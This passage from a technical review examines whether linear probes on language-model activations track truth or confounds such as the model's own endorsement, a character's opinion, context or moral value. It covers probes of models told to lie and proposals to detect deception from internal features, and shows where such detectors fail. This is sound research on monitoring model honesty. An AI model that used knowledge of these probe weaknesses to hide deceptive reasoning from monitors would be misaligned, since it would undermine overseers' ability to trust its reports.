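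The logistic regression probe beat chance by 19 points on kinds of task it had never seen, compared with 29 points when its training data included the test dataset. So about two thirds of its advantage came from something that carries over between tasks, which a sum of directions that each work for only one task would not have produced. Of the other ten points, about two came from training on other datasets for the same kind of task and about eight from training on the test dataset itself, mostly in the two summarisation datasets. The difference-of-means probe gained hardly anything from the extra data, presumably because one dataset barely changes an average over more than forty.

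Adding more kinds of task improved transfer, but extra examples barely helped. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if pooling works by averaging out the signals specific to each task. Transfer was also better in Mistral-7B, where the difference-of-means probe averaged 77.1%.

Liu and colleagues interpret these results as signs of a universal truthfulness hyperplane, the boundary between true and false that a linear probe defines. However, their probes combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so the result isn't a single direction in the residual stream. Residual-stream probes were at least three points less accurate. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses what the probes detect, and left that to future work.

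Some of the transfer between tasks might also come from a cue unrelated to truth, GPT-4's writing style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the wrong answers for datasets that supply only right ones, so a probe could learn to detect its style on the training tasks and use it again on the summaries. But style can't account for all the transfer, because the probes also worked on datasets that come with their own wrong options. The difference-of-means probe reached 73% on stories with two possible endings and 71% on questions about causes and effects.

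Cho and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind on eight models. They trained probes on right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, then applied them to SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to check). For comparison, they trained joint probes on several datasets, each time leaving out the one they were testing on. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three test sets.

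| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets, without the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Joint training helped all five instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) but did little for the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are also smaller, and Cho and colleagues note that they can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference. Mistral's large gain is uncertain because its transfer results varied a lot between runs.

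The comparison probably overstates the benefit of pooling. TruthfulQA is an unusual training set because its questions invite popular misconceptions. A probe trained on SciQ may transfer better to CommonsenseQA than one trained on TruthfulQA, so the joint probe's gain could come from SciQ alone. Comparing the joint probe with the best probe trained on just one of its source datasets would show how much pooling itself contributes.

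Cho and colleagues also left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of the averages. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The researchers explain this by saying that HaluEval has a different truth direction, and they report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions. But unrelated scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Qwen2-7B's AUROC of 0.24 corresponds to a Mahalanobis similarity of about −0.5, so the two probes tend to disagree.

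HaluEval's labels may also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to truth. Even the smallest GPT-2 model had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but only 0.58 on SciQ. Given its low score on SciQ's science questions, the model is unlikely to be separating HaluEval's answers by whether they are correct. A difference in length or style between the right and wrong answers would be enough to explain the high score.

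Some of the failed transfer came from how the researchers fitted the probes. On Qwen2-7B, a TruthfulQA probe that used all 3,584 dimensions had AUROCs of 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. First reducing the activations to the five directions that varied most closely with the TruthfulQA labels raised the AUROCs to 0.64 and 0.61. The model and the training examples were the same, so the first results underestimated what the datasets share.

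The answers in these tests came from the datasets. When Qwen2-7B chose its own answers to CommonsenseQA questions, the AUROC of a similar detector fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

### Evidence of use within one dataset

Cho and colleagues also steered six models with directions learned from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested the effect on the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the share of wrong answers fell from 61% at the strongest negative setting to 52% at the strongest positive one. Random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned one changed that share by less than one percentage point. Across the six models, the learned directions changed it by 3 to 10 points.

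This is better evidence of use than Ying and colleagues' steering result, because the effects are larger and the experiment has controls. But both the direction and the test came from TruthfulQA, and the researchers graded answers by counting the words they shared with reference answers. The experiment doesn't show whether a direction learned from several datasets would reduce errors on a new one.

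Cho and colleagues also claim that the causal effect fits into five dimensions or fewer. To test this, they swapped part of the activation between right and wrong answers and checked whether the swap changed the prediction of a classifier trained on stored activations. They never ran the language model on the altered activations, so the result puts an upper limit on the number of dimensions the classifier needs, but not on the number the model uses.

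### Separating a shared feature from a sum

The most direct design would train joint probes on one domain, then two, then more, and test each on the same held-out domain. Performance there should rise if the domains share a feature, because the signals specific to each domain average out, and stay near chance if the joint probe is only a sum of those signals. The held-out domain should also differ from the others in format. SciQ and CommonsenseQA are so alike that transfer between them is weak evidence of a general truth feature. With Ying and colleagues' data, this would mean training on everything except sycophantic lies and testing on those, then doing the same for expectation-inverted lies.

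Erasure could provide a second test. An experimenter would set aside two domains between which probes transfer at least partly, learn a joint direction from all the other domains, and erase it from the activations of those two. The direction could not be a sum that includes the two domains' own signals, because it would be learned without their labels. If the transfer depends on a general feature, erasing this direction should weaken the transfer more than erasing a direction for something unrelated, such as topic.

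## Tests in which truth and another signal conflict

Two probes can transfer to each other, and even work on held-out tasks, because both track something that accompanies truth in every dataset, such as likely wording or the model's agreement. Adding datasets of the same kind does not help, because they contain the same signal. The remedy is to build examples in which a probe that tracks truth would give different scores from one that tracks another signal.

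### A four-cell example

In a test of correctness and assent, a model answers questions and then endorses or rejects each answer, and an answer key marks each answer correct or wrong. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Half the answers are correct, and the model endorses 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones.

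The table gives each probe's average score in the four cells, followed by its AUROC for correctness. The last column covers only the conflict cases, meaning correct answers the model rejects and wrong answers it endorses.

| Probe weights | Correct, endorsed | Correct, rejected | Wrong, endorsed | Wrong, rejected | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
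| Endorsement only, (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Difference of means for correctness, (1, 1.6) | 4.2 | −2.2 | 2.2 | −4.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last probe is trained only on correctness labels, and it has the highest AUROC on the full dataset because it combines both signals. But it nearly always ranks the wrong answer higher on the conflict cases. A linear discriminant trained on the same labels would give the second coordinate less weight, but its AUROC on the conflict cases would still be only 0.36.

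An experimenter who has all four cells can separate the two directions. The experimenter subtracts wrong from correct answers among the endorsed ones, does the same among the rejected ones, and averages the two differences. The result is (2, 0), which has no endorsement component. The equivalent calculation for endorsement gives (0, 4).

### Probes that follow a character's opinion

Unsupervised probes are especially exposed to this problem, because no labels tie them to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective of contrast-consistent search does not single out truth. For a contrast pair in which the probe gives the "true" copy a probability of *p*⁺ and the "false" copy *p*⁻, that objective is to minimise

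$$\left(p^{+}+p^{-}-1\right)^2+\min\left(p^{+},p^{-}\right)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes one of them toward zero.

The proof constructs a probe that meets both demands while following an arbitrary feature. The feature can be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. If the question mentions one, the probe outputs 1 for the "true" copy and 0 for the "false" copy. Otherwise, it does the reverse. This probe tracks only whether a question mentions a banana, but its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, because the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero.

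By a second theorem, any probe can be changed to match any other classifier without changing its loss. Wherever the two disagree, both of the probe's probabilities are replaced with one minus their value. This only changes the sign of *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1, so the first term of the loss, which is the square of that quantity, stays the same. The second term also stays the same after a small correction that makes it treat probabilities near 0 and 1 alike.

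These theorems concern probes in general, but a linear probe can follow the banana feature only if some direction in the activations represents the combination of feature and verdict. Experiments have to show whether this happens. Farquhar and colleagues made contrast pairs from film reviews, using the verdicts "positive" and "negative", and ended both prompts in each pair with the same randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed". In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Principal component analysis and clustering detected the random word instead, as did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights.

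In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. Unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their predictions mostly did not depend on the review. The effect was clear in Chinchilla after one statement of her opinion, but in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, it was clear only after several repetitions.

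A third experiment left the opinion unstated. Alice classified texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

The activations probably still contained the sentiment of the reviews. Plots showed groups for positive and negative reviews within the larger groups for Alice's opinion. Supervised probes also did well throughout, although Farquhar and colleagues report their accuracy on the training data, not new examples.

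These tests rule out truth as the explanation of what an unsupervised probe finds, but the right explanation is less clear. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the verdict, without any representation of Alice's beliefs. The probe may instead detect the expected answer, since a prompt in which everybody copies Alice makes her opinion the likely next word. The same explanation is possible for Maiya and colleagues' quality judgements, because they shared a prompt template. If two datasets both included a character like Alice, their unsupervised probes could be almost identical even if neither tracked sentiment or topic.

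### Correctness against the model's own verdict

A supervised probe trained to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones may instead detect something subtler, the model's own judgement of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (July 2026), Lu tested the two signals against each other in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematical problems with numerical answers and questions about which actor played a given character in a film.

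Each model wrote eight answers to every question. Where these included both correct and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each, so neither the difficulty nor the topic of a question could distinguish the two classes. Lu then asked the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only pairs for which the model put at least 70% of its probability on one of the two words for each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the Yes-or-No question.

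The verdicts were often wrong, so there were many cases in which verdict and truth conflicted. Qwen2.5-7B judged 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong answers in mathematics to be correct, and Qwen2.5-14B judged 1,314 of its 2,370 correct answers to be wrong. These rates apply only to questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Lu first computed an ordinary difference of means between correct and wrong answers in one domain and used it to rank the conflict cases in the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to rank above correct answers that the model rejected. The AUROC for this inverted ranking was between 0.57 and 0.87. This matches the third probe in the four-cell example.

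Lu then used all four cells to compute balanced directions for endorsement and correctness. The table gives each direction's AUROC for its own label on conflict cases in the other domain, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Endorsement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Endorsement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
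| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The endorsement direction transferred in every case, even though mathematics takes several steps of reasoning and the film questions only require a name. The correctness direction always had an AUROC below 0.5. On conflict cases, an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness is equivalent to 0.78 for endorsement, so the supposed correctness direction was another endorsement probe.

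Averaging over the cells should have removed the effect of endorsement, but it may not have, because Lu's labels don't record how strongly the model endorses an answer. An answer counts as endorsed whether the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 or 0.99, and correct answers may get the higher probabilities.

Suppose correct answers lie 0.5 higher on both coordinates and wrong answers 0.5 lower, while endorsement raises the second coordinate by 2 and rejection lowers it by 2. The balanced correctness direction is then (1, 1). A correct but rejected answer, at (0.5, −1.5), scores −1 on this direction, and a wrong but endorsed one, at (−0.5, 1.5), scores 1. The wrong answer ranks higher even though the first coordinate contains a real correctness signal.

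Lu's controls mostly rule out answer likelihood, one of the rival explanations. The gap between the two directions remained in all eight transfers after Lu removed the linear effects of the answer's length and average log probability. Neither random directions nor directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced the result. The result also held for supplied answers from MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the endorsement direction had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.82 and the correctness direction between 0.21 and 0.49.

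These results favour a signal that transfers across domains but follows the model's assent rather than correctness. They agree with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a probe in Gemma followed the model's verdict much more closely than the right answer. But the test makes a correctness signal hard to detect. If a model judges an answer using its best information, its verdict conflicts with the truth only when that information is misleading. A probe could track correctness in those cases only if the activations contained information that the model didn't use in its verdict.

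Within mathematics, Llama's correctness direction did rank conflict cases correctly, so such information may sometimes exist. But the direction did not transfer to films. Lu also tested only difference-of-means directions, so a probe trained on enough conflict cases might do better.

A mistaken belief would produce the same scores as mere assent. Lu notes that the verdict may reflect familiarity, fluency or a commitment to the answer already given. Separating belief from assent requires cases where a model endorses something it would otherwise judge false.

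### Instructions to lie

One way to produce such cases is to tell the model to give false verdicts. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False". One prompt asked the model to be honest, another was neutral, and a third told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. A model can only be wrong this often if it has information about which statements are true. Long and colleagues say that all the models they tested readily followed the instruction, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

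Long and colleagues then trained probes at every layer of the Llama and Gemma models, using the last token before the answer. The probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts, and accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal persists despite the instruction to lie, and that the model reverses its answer at a later stage.

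The design can't show this, because it uses a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. Logistic regression can fit these labels with either a direction that represents the planned answer or a direction that represents truth with its sign reversed.

Training a probe under the honest prompt and applying it without retraining under the deceptive prompt would show whether it follows truth or the planned answer. A probe that follows truth should still rank true statements higher, while one that follows the planned answer should rank them lower. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies, in which a user asks for dishonesty and true statements count as lies, come closer to this design.

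Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The average features were similar under honest and neutral prompts but changed considerably under the deceptive prompt. For statements about cities, the change was sharpest around layers 10 to 15 of Llama. Some features changed enough that the researchers propose using them to detect deception.

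But an average over all statements includes the effect of the prompt itself, such as the words "dishonest" and "deceptive". A shift that affects true and false statements equally doesn't change the direction between them. So either truth or the planned answer could still explain the probes, and the feature changes may represent the instruction instead of the lie.

### Evidence in the context

A statement's truth can also conflict with what the surrounding text implies. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how probes respond to a premise placed before a statement. In one dataset, for example, the premise is that four children are playing in some water, and the statement is that the children are wet. In the other, EntailmentBank, the premises are facts relevant to a school science question. The prompt labels each premise and statement as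 correct or incorrect.

In Llama-2-7B, premises changed a probe's output on science questions that the model could already answer, even when the probe was trained without premises. A logistic regression probe gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises. If the probe followed settled facts about the world, the premises should hardly have affected its output.

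Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since evidence should change a belief, but the probes also responded to premises that gave no evidence. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence and compared the resulting change in score with the change caused by the real premise. For the same probe, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.90, so irrelevant text moved the score about as much as relevant text did. A probe trained with premises present had lower ratios, 0.52 and 0.58. Relevant premises move the score in a consistent direction, but much of the sensitivity to context is unrelated to evidence.

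Another test labelled the supporting premise "incorrect". This label should remove the premise's support for the statement if the probe follows what the text asserts, but should make no difference if the model relies on its own judgement of the premise. On EntailmentBank, a probe trained with premises gave supported statements an average probability of 0.92 when the premise was labelled "correct" and 0.60 when it was labelled "incorrect", which suggests that the text's assertion mattered a lot. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning strengthened this effect in the later layers.

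On the dataset about pictures, the corresponding probe gave 0.90 and 0.81. The probe probably responded to the association between children playing in water and being wet, whether or not the text asserted the premise. The model's own opinion is a less likely explanation for why the label was ignored, because the model can't see the picture and so has no basis for an opinion. The best-supported candidate here is plausibility given the words in the context, with truth according to the text as a second candidate on the science questions.

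Schouten and colleagues also moved the premise's activations along a probe direction in Llama-2-13B and measured how the following statement scored along the same direction. Making a supporting premise look less true lowered the probe's probability that the statement was true by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to affect how the model processes the next sentence. Because the outcome was another probe score, the experiment does not show that the model's answers would change.

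*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that context changes truth directions. Added context usually increased the separation between true and false statements, and in most cases relevant context changed the directions more than random context did. The comparison with random context covers only the last layer, so irrelevant text could still have strong effects in earlier layers.

### Moral value against grammar and price

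A probe for text quality might instead detect general approval, which could combine fluency, coherence and other merits. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested for this by varying moral value independently of grammatical quality and price. They used 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very immoral, such as selling fake cancer medicine, to very moral, such as donating a kidney. They wrote each sentence with four levels of grammatical error, which gave 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar intact and added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist.

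People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings, but many models did not. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. The table shows how closely models' ratings followed the intended value and human ratings of morality.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Economic ratings: with price | Economic ratings: with morality |
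|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The large closed models mostly kept morality and grammar apart, but some smaller closed models mixed morality with economic value. The evidence on grammar is stronger because people rated the same sentences, whereas the researchers compared the models' ratings of economic value only with retail prices. The models rated whole sentences, so a person doing the same might also assign a kidney donation more economic value than the watch in the background.

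The influence ran mainly from morality to the other ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, ratings of morality had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings of morality and only 0.06 with human ratings of grammar. The results fit better with moral content affecting other judgements than with a single axis of approval behind all the ratings, which should have made ungrammatical sentences seem less moral too.

When Cho, Li and Leshinskaya selected sentences whose probability was similar across grammar levels, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of morality and grammar still had a correlation of 0.40. Sentence probability is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation in this model, even though immoral and ungrammatical sentences may both be rare.

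They used separate example sentences to compute a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value, then projected the test sentences' activations onto these directions. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the morality and grammar scores had a correlation of 0.75, which is the Mahalanobis similarity of the two directions on the test sentences. The design ensures that this correlation doesn't arise merely because moral sentences are better written. As in the ratings, grammar scores depended on both morality and grammar, while morality scores depended only on morality. The correlation was highest at layer 21, so 0.75 overstates the typical overlap.

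The similarity between morality and price changed sign with depth, from 0.37 at layer 9 to −0.80 at layer 17, where more moral sentences scored as cheaper. The same reversal appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B. A stable direction for general approval would not change sign like this, although morality evidently still affects the price direction.

While the models rated the sentences, the researchers then subtracted the component along the morality direction twice, which reverses it instead of removing it, because subtracting it once had not produced reliable effects. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. Grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The other two models gave similar results, and ratings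 of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals did not change consistently.

This is good evidence that the morality direction affects other judgements, but simply reversing the moral signal can't explain the improvement. If an economic rating were the sum of a price signal and a moral signal, the reversal would leave the rating's correlation with price unchanged, because morality and price are almost uncorrelated in these sentences. The intervention must have weakened the influence of morality, perhaps by producing activations that later layers could not process normally.

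Base models showed the same overlap in their activations, so the overlap does not depend on training with human approval. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya suspect that it comes from ordinary text, which uses "good" to describe actions, sentences and objects. A probe for one kind of quality could then transfer to another because both partly track moral content. The same design, with truth in place of grammar, could test the proposal that a single axis represents both "good" and "true".

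## Steering and ablation across kinds of judgement

Interventions can test whether a model uses a signal that two tasks seem to share. The experimenter finds a direction on one task, moves the activations along it during another, and checks whether the judgements change as predicted. If they do, the two tasks share at least part of the computation that turns activations into answers. The interventions in earlier sections had mixed results. Removing the directions of quality probes left a judge's verdicts almost unchanged, and intervening on a general truth direction made wrong answers slightly more likely. However, reversing a morality direction changed ratings of grammar and price.

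### An axis from value statements

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the boldest claim based on such interventions. They argue that models judge what is good and what is true along a single axis, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. They gave their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 175 value statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". In one version of the task, the model answered "A" to support a statement or "B" to oppose it. In the other, it rated its support from 0 to 9.

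To find the axis, they used 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and computed the first principal component. At layer 28 of 48, this axis accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and scores along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's preference for supporting the statement. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. They chose layer 28 because the axes from the A/B version and the rating version were most similar there, with their weights correlating at 0.761.

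They then added multiples of the A/B axis to the activations while the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. Pushing towards "support" made its judgements more positive, and pushing the other way made them more negative. The effect appeared both when the model answered "M" or "N" and when it gave a rating from 0 to 9, so the axis can't simply stand for the letter "A".

As a control, Lu and colleagues asked the model to choose between two words after a meaningless string of Xs. In 80 pairs, one word was more positive than the other, as in "happy" and "sad". The other 20 pairs were neutral, such as "tea" and "coffee". Steering strongly affected the choice between positive and negative words (a slope of 0.80) but had no significant effect on the neutral pairs (0.03). The order of the words varied, so the model wasn't choosing whichever came first.

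However, the neutral pairs are a weaker control than they seem. Neither "tea" nor "coffee" is the positive option, so the effects on different pairs could cancel out. Steering could favour "tea" over "coffee" and "winter" over "summer", and the average slope could still be close to zero. The slopes for individual pairs would show whether steering affected neutral choices.

### High correlations between different directions

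Lu and colleagues derived two more axes in the same way. For the valence axis, the model classified single words as "Positive" or "Negative". For the truth axis, it answered "right" or "wrong" to 100 statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". Scores along the judgement axis had a correlation of 0.964 with scores along the valence axis on the words, and 0.995 with scores along the truth axis on the alphabet statements. A truth axis derived from simple sums gave a similar correlation of 0.988.

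These figures compare scores, as Mahalanobis similarity does, but the axes themselves are much less alike. The correlation between their weights, which nearly equals their cosine, was 0.556 for the judgement and valence axes and 0.640 for the judgement and truth axes, which correspond to angles of about 56 and 50 degrees. These cosines are still about 40 and 46 standard deviations above the average for random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions.

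The scores can agree so closely at such an angle because the truth axis is the main axis of variation in the alphabet data. Let θ be the angle between the two axes. The judgement axis then has a part along the truth axis and a part perpendicular to it. If the variance of the data along the perpendicular part is *r* times the variance along the truth axis, the correlation between the scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+r\sin^2\theta}}$$

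A cosine of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.995 give an *r* of about 0.007, so the alphabet statements hardly vary along the part of the judgement axis that differs from the truth axis. This is unsurprising, because the hundred short statements follow one template and differ only in their letters and in whether the model will answer "right" or "wrong". Statements with more varied content might have given a lower correlation.

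The formula also shows that zero is the wrong baseline for these correlations. Suppose the truth axis accounted for 26.3% of the variance in its data, with the rest spread evenly over the other dimensions. Scores along a random direction would then typically correlate with the truth scores at nearly 0.4, positive or negative. The reported correlations are far above that, so the axes do share something, but a correlation of 0.995 greatly overstates how similar their directions are.

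### Truth or the coming answer

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis in eight models. The table gives the similarity between the weights of the judgement axis and those of the other two axes. The last three columns show, for the alphabet statements, how well scores along the judgement axis predicted the model's own answers, how well they predicted the truth, and how often the model was right.

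| Model | Similarity to valence axis | Similarity to truth axis | AUROC for own answers | AUROC for truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.327 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.677 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
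| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.556 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.473 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.595 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's answer better than it predicted the truth, which is why Lu and colleagues use the term "assent". This result fits the conflict tests in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes*, where the signal that transferred followed the model's endorsement. The perfect AUROCs of 1.000 for Mistral and Gemma may depend on only a few examples of the rarer answer, though, because an accuracy of 51% suggests that these models gave the same answer to almost every statement.

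The largest model is an exception. Its axis ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly, even though 22% of the model's answers were wrong, so the axis can't simply be a copy of the answer. The model may have favoured one of the two answer words while its activations still ranked the statements correctly.

In the other models, the axis might represent the upcoming answer, since the activations are from the last token before it. The format changes rule out some versions of this explanation. An axis for a particular word or letter would not have transferred from "A" and "B" to "M" and "N" and to digits. An axis for the option named first would have lowered the ratings, because the rating prompts mention 0 before 9.

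But the prompts never reverse the labels. "A" always means support, "M" always means positive, and 9 is always the favourable end of the scale. If 0 meant complete support instead, steering in the same direction should lower the ratings if the axis represents the model's opinion, but raise them if it represents high numbers.

In most of these tasks the favourable verdict is also the affirmative one, so reversing the labels would still not separate valence from assent. Asking "Is this headline negative?" would separate them, because "yes" would then be an unfavourable verdict. Statements such as "Smoking causes cancer", which are true but describe something bad, could similarly separate truth from valence. A quarter of the positive and negative word pairs concern truth or reasoning, including "true" and "false", so the valence axis may already contain a truth signal. The results are good evidence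 that many tasks share an axis for favourable verdicts, but only weak evidence that models represent goodness and truth as the same property.

### Steering the explanation

In further experiments, Lu and colleagues asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering. The questions were about 30 facts from TruthfulQA and the alphabetical order of 30 pairs of words. They steered the model towards or away from the right answer, and another model, DeepSeek R1, graded the explanations.

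Steering the model away from the right answer made it wrong more often, and it often gave a false explanation that fitted its answer. For example, it claimed that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". On a steering scale from −1 to 1, each unit away from the truth multiplied the odds of such an explanation, relative to a sound one, by about 11 for alphabetical order and 19 for facts. Steering also shifted the model's position on controversial claims. When Lu and colleagues steered it as strongly as they could towards agreement, only 36.7% of its arguments were sound, compared with 66.7% when they steered it equally strongly towards disagreement.

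They call this the "subordination of reasoning", meaning that the axis sets a verdict and the model then produces reasons to support it. But they added the axis to the activations of every token, including tokens in the explanation. Steering could therefore have made the model affirm a false step such as "'i' comes before 'h'" without setting a verdict in advance.

Some of their sample replies don't fit the proposed mechanism well. Under strong steering, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly explained that "house" comes before "ice", then answered "right" to the opposite claim, so steering changed the answer but not the explanation. Qwen2.5-7B made the false claim about "i" and "h" without steering. An experimenter could steer only during the explanation, or only during the answer, to find out which depends on the other.

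The basic effects replicated in all eight models. Steering along each model's own judgement axis changed its value and sentiment judgements and led to more false but consistent explanations on the factual questions. The test of reasoning about alphabetical order covered only four Qwen models, because the others were right less than 80% of the time without steering.

### A shared evaluator with separate outputs

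A language model's verdict can depend on the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such inconsistency arises when a model forms a judgement or when it turns that judgement into an answer. Five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters judged whether sentences were grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a chatbot's response was and how positive a review was. Each task had a version with ratings from 1 to 5 and one with verbal labels such as "Yes" and "No".

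Feldhus and colleagues compared prompts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection between parts of the model contributed to the difference in rating. The connections that contributed most formed the circuit for each task. They call the part shared by the rating and label versions of a task the Latent Evaluator, and the parts specific to each version Task Formatters. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

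They also tested whether a direction from one task steers the evaluator's ratings on another. To get the direction, they averaged the differences between the evaluator's activations for high-rated and low-rated examples. They then added twice this average to the activations during the second task. The table shows the effect on the average rating.

| Model | Direction from grammar ratings, tested on ratings of logical consistency | Direction from yes/no similarity, tested on similarity ratings |
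|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

Steering with a direction from grammar raised ratings of logical consistency in every model. In Gemma-3-12B, ten sets of random directions of the same length all lowered them, so the effect depends on the direction and not only on its length. But the direction from the yes/no version of the similarity task mostly failed to raise ratings on the same task. Feldhus and colleagues take this as evidence that the formatters are separate.

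A simpler explanation is that the grammar direction represents a high number. All the rating prompts end with "Rating:", and 5 is always the best score. In four of the five models, steering brought the average rating close to 5 with little variation between examples, so it overrode the content of the sentences. In Gemma-3-12B, the three attention heads that Feldhus and colleagues identify as shared evaluators are in the last three of 48 layers, where the model is about to choose its next token. This may also be why the yes/no direction failed here, while Lu and colleagues' A/B axis, taken from a middle layer of another model, did change ratings.

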